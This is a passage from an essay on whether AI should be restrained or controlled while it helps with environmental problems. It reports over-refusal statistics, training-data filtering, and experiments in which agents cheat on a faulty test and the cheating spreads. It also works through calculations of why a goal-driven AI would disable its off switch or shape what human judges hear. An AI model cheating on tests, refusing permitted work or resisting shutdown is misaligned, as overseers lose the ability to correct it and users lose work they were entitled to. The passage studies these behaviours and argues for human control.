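| Proposing new materials for batteries or carbon capture | Narrow, in use |
| Controlling the hot gas in a fusion reactor | Narrow, shown in experiments |
| Choosing which materials to make, testing them and planning their manufacture | Possibly general |
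| Designing a fusion plant that sells affordable electricity | Possibly general |
| Inventing a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air | Possibly general |

Fusion appears twice because it contains both kinds of problem. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a simulator to train a narrow system to control the magnets that hold the gas in an experimental reactor. But nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so a narrow system has no successful designs to learn from.

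Narrow tools also need much less computing power. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 32 specialised chips for about four weeks. Even if the chips had run at top speed throughout, that would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a four-thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for a frontier model under California's law.

Some of the strictest proposals for a moratorium would leave tools such as flood models alone. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider human extinction a likely result of AI's present course, and want the world to be able to halt the development and deployment of frontier AI. Most definitions of frontier AI exclude flood models. A halt could still harm them indirectly, since governments might enforce it by controlling specialised chips, which weather centres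 also use.

Barnett and Scher list slower benefits from AI among the disadvantages of a halt, and they think safely resuming development could take decades of research. An invention that arrived after such a long halt would come too late to help with the deep emission cuts that the UN wants by 2035.

Critics of a halt can reply that the largest gains will come from general AI, because it can run a whole research project and operate the narrow tools itself. Some evidence comes from a laboratory, described in *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026), where OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the experiments. Over six rounds it tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells and cut the cost by 40%. People only prepared the chemicals and handled supplies.

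That result is useful, but it improved a known process and came from an existing model. A halt on new models would leave such laboratories running. The loss would be whatever later models could invent that present ones can't. It may be very large, but nobody has measured it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers can also release a model but limit what it does. They can leave dangerous material out of its training, train it to refuse some requests, filter its answers, or require a person's approval before it acts. These methods have quite different drawbacks.

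A model trained without texts on a subject is usually bad at it. Removing texts about dangerous viruses could also make the model worse at ordinary biology, or at everything else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms typical of texts on biological threats. A second program could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the team skipped this check and discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

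The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of threat-related knowledge. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities, such as common sense and general knowledge outside biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The missing knowledge was hard to put back, even by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That matters for open models, which users can retrain.

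However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example in a scientific paper. This weakens the protection, but it could also mean that science loses less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database that its model can access only for trusted users.

"Unrelated abilities" excludes closely related subjects, where a loss is most likely. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied these in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject worth keeping. They tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. With token removal, a history of a hospital might lose its sentences about drug doses and keep the rest.

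Removing tokens from the training data reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests in biology or other subjects.

These models were tiny by the standards of 2026. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. Some dangerous knowledge is also relevant to conservation. One question in the test O'Brien and colleagues used is about mutations that arise when H5N1 bird flu spreads through the air between mammals. H5N1 has killed many seabirds and seals, and a biologist trying to protect a colony might need to know the answer.

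### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, has published unusually clear figures on how removing data affects a very large model. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. During development, the model had become steadily better at breaking into software. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

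Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

The company then gave the model a hacking test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

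The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, but the removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model is still far better at hacking than the previous one.

The effect was probably modest, partly because much of hacking is understanding code, which Moonshot wanted the model to do well. The removals also came after the original pretraining, since K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start.

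Filtering seems to have reduced the model's general ability only slightly. The released model, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI systems that write and run code, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. These figures don't include K3.1 Pro's unfiltered version, so filtering could have caused a small loss that they don't show, but someone using the model to write climate simulations would be unlikely to notice it.

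People who defend software lose more, because they look for the same flaws that attackers look for. Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations secure old systems that get little attention, which would include some of the software that runs power grids. The people defending these systems now have a slightly weaker tool than Moonshot could have given them.

K3.1 Pro is a clearer example of restraint than most because Moonshot chose the limit, and the model's unfiltered version shows what it could have done without that limit.

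### Refusals and filters

Companies more often leave the knowledge in the model and try to control who gets it. They use refusal training, which rewards the model for declining certain requests, and filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. Both can hinder legitimate science, since a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask about the same virus.

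To measure how often this happens, Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of protein-design tasks. Each set contained three versions of the same task: one for an ordinary human protein, one for a protein from a serious pathogen, and one for either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. In May 2026 they ran every task five times on each of 19 models. The models refused 20% of the harmless versions, 34% of the middle ones and 42% of the riskiest. Refusal rates differed greatly between models, as a selection of them shows.

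| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Riskiest tasks refused | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

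A large difference means that a model distinguishes risky requests from harmless ones. It is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because even the riskiest tasks had a plausible research purpose. Weidener and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. Grok 4.20 and the Claude models refused these every time, though Grok had refused only 3% of the harmless tasks.

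Much of the loss to science therefore comes from refusing the wrong tasks rather than from caution itself. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused all of the riskiest tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.7, could not improve on that, yet it refused more than twice as many harmless tasks.

A refusal does most damage when an AI system is running a series of steps, because a single one can stop the whole project. If a model refuses each step with probability *r*, and refusals are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability

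(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each step of a four-step protein project were refused at rates like those in the table for harmless tasks, Grok 4.20 would have an 89% chance of finishing and Claude Opus 4.6 a 20% chance. But real refusals tend to cluster in certain subjects, so some projects would meet no refusals and others would fail every time.

Enzyme design is one of the subjects where refusals cluster. The four Anthropic models in the study refused 84% of the harmless enzyme tasks, but only 10% of those that asked for the structure of a harmless protein. Enzymes matter for the environment because they can help make substitutes for meat and dairy or break down plastic. However, the harmless tasks all concerned human proteins, so the refusal rate for environmental work may differ.

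The models in this test are already old, and safeguards can change even after a model's release. SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, has regularly tested models from ten developers on biology questions. Most results barely changed between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57%, according to the group's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

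When one AI model refuses to help researchers, they can often use another. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps to remove human DNA from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. An open model from DeepSeek answered in three and a half minutes for five cents, and the molecular biologist who had set the question graded its answer above that of Anthropic's older Opus 5. This was a single question, but it suggests that a refusal may barely hinder a scientist when other models are available. If the information was dangerous at all, the refusal protected nobody, because the open model provided it anyway.

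Narrower screens might block less. *BioFirewall* (2026) presents a screen that checks AI-written plans for editing genes and refused none of 288 legitimate plans. This is weak evidence, since 280 of the plans described the same experiment with a different gene filled in.

All of these tests concern biology, where the fear of weapons is greatest. A hydrologist who asks a model about river levels has much less reason to expect a refusal.

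### Limits on independence

Developers can also leave a model's knowledge intact but restrict what it does without a person involved. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a firm limit.

They define an AI agent as software that can make its own plans in unpredictable surroundings, and they rank such systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which step to take next and when to stop. At all these levels, people have written every function the model can use. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond any limits that people set in advance.

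Mitchell and colleagues then ask how growing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and sustainability. They find that many risks increase with autonomy, and they worry most about safety. An agent may take several steps that are harmless individually but dangerous together. If people control which functions an agent can use, they can block a dangerous one, but they can't foresee everything an agent might do with code it writes itself.

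In 1980, American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found no missiles.

Mitchell and colleagues mention hopes that AI agents will forecast floods and wildfires and reduce emissions from traffic. They also accept that greater autonomy could help AI find environmental solutions that people would not have foreseen. Yet they conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", which is hard to reconcile with that concession unless they mean only that the benefits are uncertain.

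Mitchell and colleagues' position is easier to defend as a claim about only the last step on the scale, full autonomy. An agent just below that level can still plan a project, run experiments and surprise people with the result, as long as it uses tools that people have approved. They respond similarly to those who hope that a general AI as capable as a person will solve climate change, writing that people should keep some control over any such system.

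How much is lost to that control depends heavily on where people put the checks. In the GPT-5 laboratory, a scientist who took a day to approve each of the six rounds would have delayed the work by six days. Approving each of the 36,000 mixtures, at a minute apiece, would have taken 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. A person can take ten minutes to check a flood warning issued five days ahead, but can't approve every action of software that balances a power grid from second to second. People can still set that software's limits beforehand and switch it off.

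### Germany's nuclear phase-out

No study has measured how many deaths or tonnes of carbon have resulted from limiting AI. There is a good estimate for nuclear power, which Germany gave up largely out of fear of accidents. After the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, Germany sped up the closure of its reactors, and by the end of 2017 it had shut 10 of 17.

The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated what closing the reactors cost. They used hourly power plant records and machine learning to model how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal-fired plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Burning coal releases fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. Their 2019 working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion a year. The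 version published in 2022 lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

They concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the danger of nuclear accidents would think the closures were worth this cost. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. If a Fukushima-scale disaster costs €200 billion, then even at the lowest estimate of what the closures cost, closing the ten reactors is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a disaster by at least 1.5 percentage points. The world has had two such disasters, Fukushima and Chernobyl, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, the yearly chance of one at any of the ten reactors would be about 0.1%.

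This precedent supports the rescue argument in one respect. The people who died from the extra pollution didn't know that the phase-out was the cause, and neither did their doctors, whereas a reactor accident would have been front-page news. If limiting AI leads to deaths, the victims will be just as hard to identify, so governments could easily give them too little attention.

The comparison is poor in other respects. Germany closed reactors that were already producing a known amount of electricity. The equivalent would be switching off a working flood-warning service, but most restraint on frontier AI delays systems whose usefulness is still uncertain. Germany also fell back on coal, which is deadly, whereas Anthropic's customers keep using the current model when the company postpones its next one.

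The accidents that people fear also differ. A nuclear disaster can ruin a region, and researchers can estimate from past accidents how often one happens. Many supporters of restraint fear that AI could kill everyone, and there can be no record of that happening. The reactor calculation therefore can't settle the case for AI, because anyone who repeats it has to assume a probability of catastrophe, and the answer will depend mostly on that number.

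Germany could have avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants first and reactors later. Regulators can take similar care with AI by finding out who depends on a system and what they would use without it. If a rule on frontier models would shut down a flood-warning service, for example, regulators could exempt the service until a replacement was running.

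## Whether an AI set to save the Earth needs human control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that an AI's having a good aim, such as saving the Earth, protects people much less than it seems to. Human approval takes time, and the delay may look hardest to defend with such an AI, because people usually want to be able to stop a machine in case its aims are bad.

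### Goals that leave something out

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell imagines governments asking a very capable AI for a quick way to reverse ocean acidification. The AI designs a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction, and the catalyst works. But the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people suffocate.

The figure is a little too small for the story. At sea level, losing a quarter of the oxygen would be roughly like moving to 2,400 metres, slightly above Mexico City, where millions of people live. People who already live in the high Andes would be in serious trouble, though, and a larger loss would kill nearly everyone, so the example works with a larger figure.

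In another of Russell's examples, an AI has to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and the easiest way is to get rid of the people who emit it. Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* that, according to Russell, an AI forbidden to kill anyone might instead persuade people to have fewer children, which would eventually have the same result.

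In both stories the AI does what people asked, and the harm comes from something they left out of the request. A simple example shows why such harm tends to be extreme. Suppose an AI manages 100 units of land and its goal is to store as much carbon as possible. Forest stores carbon and cropland doesn't. The best plan is to turn all 100 units into forest, and nothing in the goal makes the AI stop at 60 or 90, even if people go hungry. A rule that 50 units must stay under crops would protect that farmland, but the AI might still take the water that irrigates it.

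The planetary boundaries would make a dangerous goal for the same reason. They describe the state of the Earth, and none of the nine measures whether people have enough to eat. Ending the production of nitrogen fertiliser, for example, would quickly reduce nitrogen pollution, but Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimate that this fertiliser fed nearly half the world's population in 2008.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) generalizes the worry to goals that reward an AI for an outcome, such as curing cancer, without prescribing how to reach it. Under conditions the paper calls natural, virtually any such goal leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough, whether programmers specify the goal or the AI learns it from data. Avoiding catastrophe then requires limiting the AI's capabilities, but the rescue argument relies on greater capability to save the Earth.

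Russell thinks companies already show the problem. In an article published by the NZ Herald, he compares the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with one fixed objective, profit, and says it has "outwitted the rest of the human race". The comparison is loose, since laws and customers also influence what oil companies do. But the people who run these companies understand well what a stable climate is worth, so a lack of understanding can't be the whole problem.

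That matters for the most common objection to Russell's stories, that a modern AI would know better. A current chatbot asked how to lower carbon dioxide will suggest heat pumps and forests, because it has learned from human writing that people want to stay alive. Designers no longer have to put everything people care about into a formula. But a system can have information about what people want and still do something else.

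### Agents that break a rule they were given

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Harvard Business School researcher Vaid (2026) tested whether AI agents follow a clear rule when breaking it would earn them a better result. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent was one session of a model that submitted work.

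Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs. They told an agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was wrong, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

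Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, each piece marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with the record still empty | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
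| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

Most of the difference between 7% and 33% came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it for agents in teams, only 4 of 68 did.

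Catching cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives later agents permission and shows them how to pass, and that a rejection removes only the permission.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, who could each see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Within three rounds, cheating rose from 11% to 30% where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated,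 so cheating does not always spread.

Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid adds that another team found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

These were all programming tasks that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work, and nothing in them resembles a plan to harm people. But they weaken the reply that a modern AI would know better, because the rule was in every agent's instructions. Environmental work also has tests that a system could pass in the wrong way. If a satellite check counts tree cover, for example, a plantation of one fast-growing species might pass as a restored forest,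 and other agents might copy the method. Amodei regards the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a sign of serious misalignment, and he fears that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and keeping acceptances reversible. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. So people who supervise such agents need to do more than stop the one that cheated, because other agents may have seen its work.

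### Why an AI might protect its off switch

If an AI is doing harm, the natural response is to turn it off. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might control thinking machines by cutting the power "at strategic moments". Some researchers believe turning an AI off will always be easy, because a machine has no instinct to survive unless somebody builds one in.

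In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it usually can't achieve its goal while it is off. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone has switched it off.

Suppose an AI's goal is to plant as many trees as possible, and it can plant a billion a year for 50 years. If it estimates a 10% chance that people will switch it off halfway through, the expected loss is 0.1 × 25 billion = 2.5 billion trees. If disabling the switch takes a day, the AI would lose about 3 million. An AI whose only goal is planting trees will therefore disable the switch, and the same calculation applies if its goal is measured in tonnes of carbon or in paperclips.

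There are exceptions. A system that is about to finish its task loses little by stopping, and one that expected a better replacement with the same goal would have good reason to step aside. The problem arises when people want to stop the AI because they want something else, such as returning some land to farming, which is when they most need the off switch.

Designers could add a rule against interfering with the switch, but a system that still aims for more trees would have reason to look for ways around it. It might hide news that would make people want to use the switch, or talk them out of using it. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), an essay on *Human Compatible*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom filled much of an earlier book with examples of such rules failing.

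An AI is correctable, or "corrigible", if it doesn't resist when people change it or switch it off. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an AI's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best result of that approach was an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a weak safeguard because any small advantage in disabling the switch could lead the AI to do it.

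### The off-switch game

Russell proposes a different kind of goal, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) sets out in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Slate Star Codex illustrates the idea with an AI that has started turning its owner's dog into paperclips. When the owner shouts and lunges for the switch, the AI takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood what the owner wants, so letting the owner switch it off serves its goal.

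Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell turned this into a game between a human and a robot. The robot has a plan whose true value to the human is *U*. The human can tell whether *U* is positive, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can carry out the plan without asking, which yields *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
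3. It can defer, which means showing the plan to the human, who either allows it or switches the robot off.

A human who judges correctly allows the plan if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0. If E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

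The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. This resembles the familiar result that free advice from someone who is always right can't make a decision worse on average.

#### A worked example

Suppose an AI plans to scatter iron over part of the ocean, so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. It gives the plan a probability of 0.8 of being worth +100, in arbitrary units, and 0.2 of being worth −200 because it ruins fisheries. Acting alone yields an average of

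0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40

The expected value is 0 if the AI switches itself off and 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it defers to a perfect human judge, who stops the plan in the bad cases. This is double the expected value of letting the AI act without human control, even though its plan is probably good.

Real judges make mistakes. If the human errs at a rate *e*, vetoing that share of good plans and approving the same share of bad ones, deferring yields

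80(1 − *e*) − 40*e* = 80 − 120*e*

This is more than 40 as long as *e* is below one third, so people who are wrong a quarter of the time would still be worth asking.

The rescue argument accuses people of selfishness more than of carelessness. To include that, *U* has to stand for the plan's value to everyone and everything that matters, including other species, which goes beyond the original game. A selfish human might then veto a good plan because it makes beef expensive. If people veto a share *v* of the good plans and approve a share *a* of the bad ones, deferring yields 80(1 − *v*) − 40*a*, which beats acting alone if

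2*v* + *a* < 1

| Who decides | Good plans vetoed | Bad plans approved | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 0% | 100% | 40 |
| A perfect judge | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| A fairly careful judge | 10% | 10% | 68 |
| A coin toss | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| A selfish judge who only vetoes | 50% | 0% | 40 |
| A selfish judge who also approves harm | 40% | 40% | 32 |

If people's only fault is that they selfishly veto good plans, keeping them in control works better than letting the AI act alone unless they veto at least half of those plans. Showing that humans are biased therefore isn't enough to show that they should give up control. But selfish people usually approve some harmful plans too. A rancher who opposes a new forest may also welcome a plan that clears an old one, and control by people who make both mistakes can be worse than no human control.

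The answer also depends on how much damage the iron could do in the one in five chance that the plan goes wrong. If it could do only 50 units, acting alone would yield 70, and human control would do worse than that if the human vetoed more than one good plan in eight. If it could do 10,000 units, acting alone would yield −1,920, so the AI would do better to switch itself off. Deferring to the human would be better than switching off only if the human's error rate were below about 4%.

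Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more reliable kind of human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their version the human allows a plan with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*U*/*β*</sup>)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and a larger *β* means a more erratic human. With *β* = 50, the human allows the good iron plan 88% of the time and the bad one only 2% of the time, and deferring yields about 70. The assumption fits someone deciding whether to touch a hot stove. It fits large environmental plans less well, because damage to a fishery may take years to appear, and the plans with the highest stakes may be the hardest to judge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumption and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice turns out to depend on only five statistics.

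An AI that is unsure what people want should also be more careful with everything else. Russell (2022) reports in *If We Succeed* that such a system will generally avoid changing parts of the world when it doesn't know how much people value them. If it were unsure whether people cared about the oxygen in the air, it would look for another way to treat the oceans, or ask them.

### An AI that is sure it is right

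The robot in the game defers because it is uncertain, so its reason to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. If the AI is 99% sure that the iron plan is good, acting alone yields 97 and deferring yields 99 − 101*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. Deferring is then better only if the human is right more than about 98% of the time, and few committees are that reliable. If the AI is completely certain, any chance of human error gives it a reason to act without human approval.

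Sometimes it is right for an AI not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Someone who expects AI to become much wiser than people might say that all of humanity will soon be in the toddler's position. Apart from the political objections to this, the comparison assumes that the AI's confidence is justified. The car's task is clear, and adults can check how well it drives. Nobody has restored a planet's climate before, so there is no record to show whether an AI that is 99% sure of its plan should be that confident.

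Overconfidence can lead an AI to act alone when human control would produce a better result. Suppose the AI is 99% sure its plan is good, but the true probability is still 80%. If it acts alone, the average result is 40, whereas a human with a 10% error rate would have raised it to 68. The AI can't discover this from its own calculation, because at 99% confidence acting alone looks better. Making the AI as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because it would then have no idea which plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident system is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

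An AI can also become more confident for good reasons. In the game, the robot can learn about *U* only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An AI that had studied everything people have written and done might learn little from another objection. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

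The problem is worse if the AI has learned within too narrow a range of possibilities. In an example from Russell's book that Slate Star Codex retells, a robot concludes that someone values a paperclip at 80 cents, when the person actually values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that a value could change with the day, no amount of evidence will lead it to the truth. An environmental AI whose designers had only considered what rivers are worth as water supplies would have the same difficulty understanding people who wanted a river left wild, and might explain their protests as confusion. In 2018, Ryan Carey made the related point that a programming error in the AI's starting assumptions can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

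The result can also fail when neither side makes an error, because the human and the AI know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and an AI who each see only part of the situation. Even if the human reasons perfectly, the AI may then do better by avoiding shutdown. For example, an AI's sensor readings might prove that a dam is safe, while an engineer who can't see them sensibly orders the AI to stop filling the reservoir. The AI could share the readings, but people can absorb only a small part of what such a system records.

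### Humans who are misled or slow

In the game, the human's answer is valuable because it depends on whether the plan is good. An AI that chooses what the human hears can weaken that connection. Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences, much as propaganda does, to make them easier to satisfy. If an AI describes the iron plan so skilfully that people approve it every time, whether it is good or bad, the average value falls back to 40, the same as if they didn't hold the switch.

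An AI that really aimed at *U* would have no reason to mislead the judge, since doing so halves the value of the plan. The danger comes from an AI that aims to get approval, much as Vaid's agents apparently aimed to pass the tests. People can protect themselves by having others, such as fisheries scientists with their own measurements, check the AI's account of its plan.

Slow decisions matter less for planetary repair than for many other uses of AI. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring to them on the iron plan is worth 28 more than acting alone, so the delay would have to reduce the plan's value by at least 28 to cancel the advantage. A few weeks of review will rarely reduce it that much, because a forest or an ocean experiment takes years.

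A harder practical problem is that switching the AI off may stop being safe. In the game, an AI that is off does neither good nor harm, but Russell expects thousands of AI systems to run much of ordinary life. Suppose a region relies on the AI for its electricity, so that turning it off causes a loss of 150. A perfect judge would still turn it off to avoid a loss of 200, but deferring would now yield only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50. The advantage over acting alone drops from 40 to 10, although the AI's plan and the human's judgement are as good as before. An off switch therefore loses most of its value unless people keep a backup, such as a simpler control system that can take over.

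Given these objections, the game doesn't prove that a capable AI will accept correction, and nobody has trained a frontier model to have exactly the kind of uncertainty the game describes. But most of the objections explain why an AI might not defer to people, and give people little reason to want one that doesn't. As long as people can't tell whether an AI's confidence is justified, they are better off keeping control of any plan that could go badly wrong, provided they judge such plans reasonably well.

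### Lovelock's machines

James Lovelock, the English scientist best known for the Gaia theory, thought that people could rely on something other than control. The theory holds that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted an age of intelligent machines that would far surpass humans. He called them cyborgs, though he meant fully electronic beings.

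Lovelock expected these machines to protect the climate for their own sake. His argument has three steps:

1. The machines will need a cool planet, as people do, and the Sun is slowly getting hotter.
2. Living things keep the Earth cool. Lovelock compared a slate roof on a hot day with a nearby conifer, which cools itself by evaporating water, according to the NZ Herald.
3. Silicon machines could not do this work alone, so they will need people and the rest of the living world.

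Lovelock concludes in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract published in Nautilus, that humans and machines will not go to war because "Gaia will keep the peace". If he is right, the AI does not need an off switch or any concern for people, since its own interests will lead it to look after the Earth.

Machines have less reason to keep the planet cool than Lovelock suggests. Computer chips work at temperatures that would scald a person. Warming of 3°C would ruin harvests in many places, but it would mostly just raise data centres' cooling bills. The Sun is brightening, but this will take hundreds of millions of years to matter, so it gives machines no reason to act quickly on this century's warming.

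Even a strong interest in a stable climate might not be enough to make machines protect it. Humans need a stable climate more than any machine would, yet they have crossed seven planetary boundaries. Each country gains by letting others do the work, and separate machines with separate owners or goals could easily do the same. Science Focus' *James Lovelock* reports that Lovelock told an interviewer the cyborgs "will be obliged to join us" in cooling the planet, but one could have said the same about governments in 1990, and they did not do enough to stop the warming.

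Lovelock's second step also gives people no reliable protection. Forests and ocean algae help cool the Earth, while people are at present warming it. A machine that valued life only for cooling the Earth would have reason to keep the forests and might well benefit from having fewer humans. Russell's carbon dioxide example raises the same problem, except that here the machine has the goal for its own benefit, not because people gave it that goal.

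Lovelock conceded that the arrangement might not last, writing that "eventually, organic Gaia will probably die." He thought the machines would need organic life "initially at least". According to Euronews (2019), he thought cyborgs could later cover large areas with mirrors to reflect the Sun's heat, taking over the conifers' role. Since cyborgs need neither oxygen nor water, they might then replace plants with electronic equivalents and make the Earth deadly for people.

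Machines depend on people for now because people build the power stations and make the chips. This dependence may well keep relations peaceful for some time, but it shrinks as machines take over the work, and Lovelock's argument gives them no reason to accept correction afterwards. People who wanted correctable machines would have to build them while machines still needed human help.

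## Whether a wiser AI should make the decisions

The main reason for keeping an off switch is that people can't tell whether an AI's confidence is justified. Suppose they could, and that an AI wanted what is good for people and the rest of life and judged better than any government how to bring that about. Handover means giving such an AI final authority over decisions, rather than just tasks. Some people who work on AI think humanity should eventually do this, and in November 2026 executives of the leading AI companies argued about it in public.

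### The argument for handover

The argument has three premises:

1. An AI with sound aims and better judgement than people would prevent more disasters than people do.
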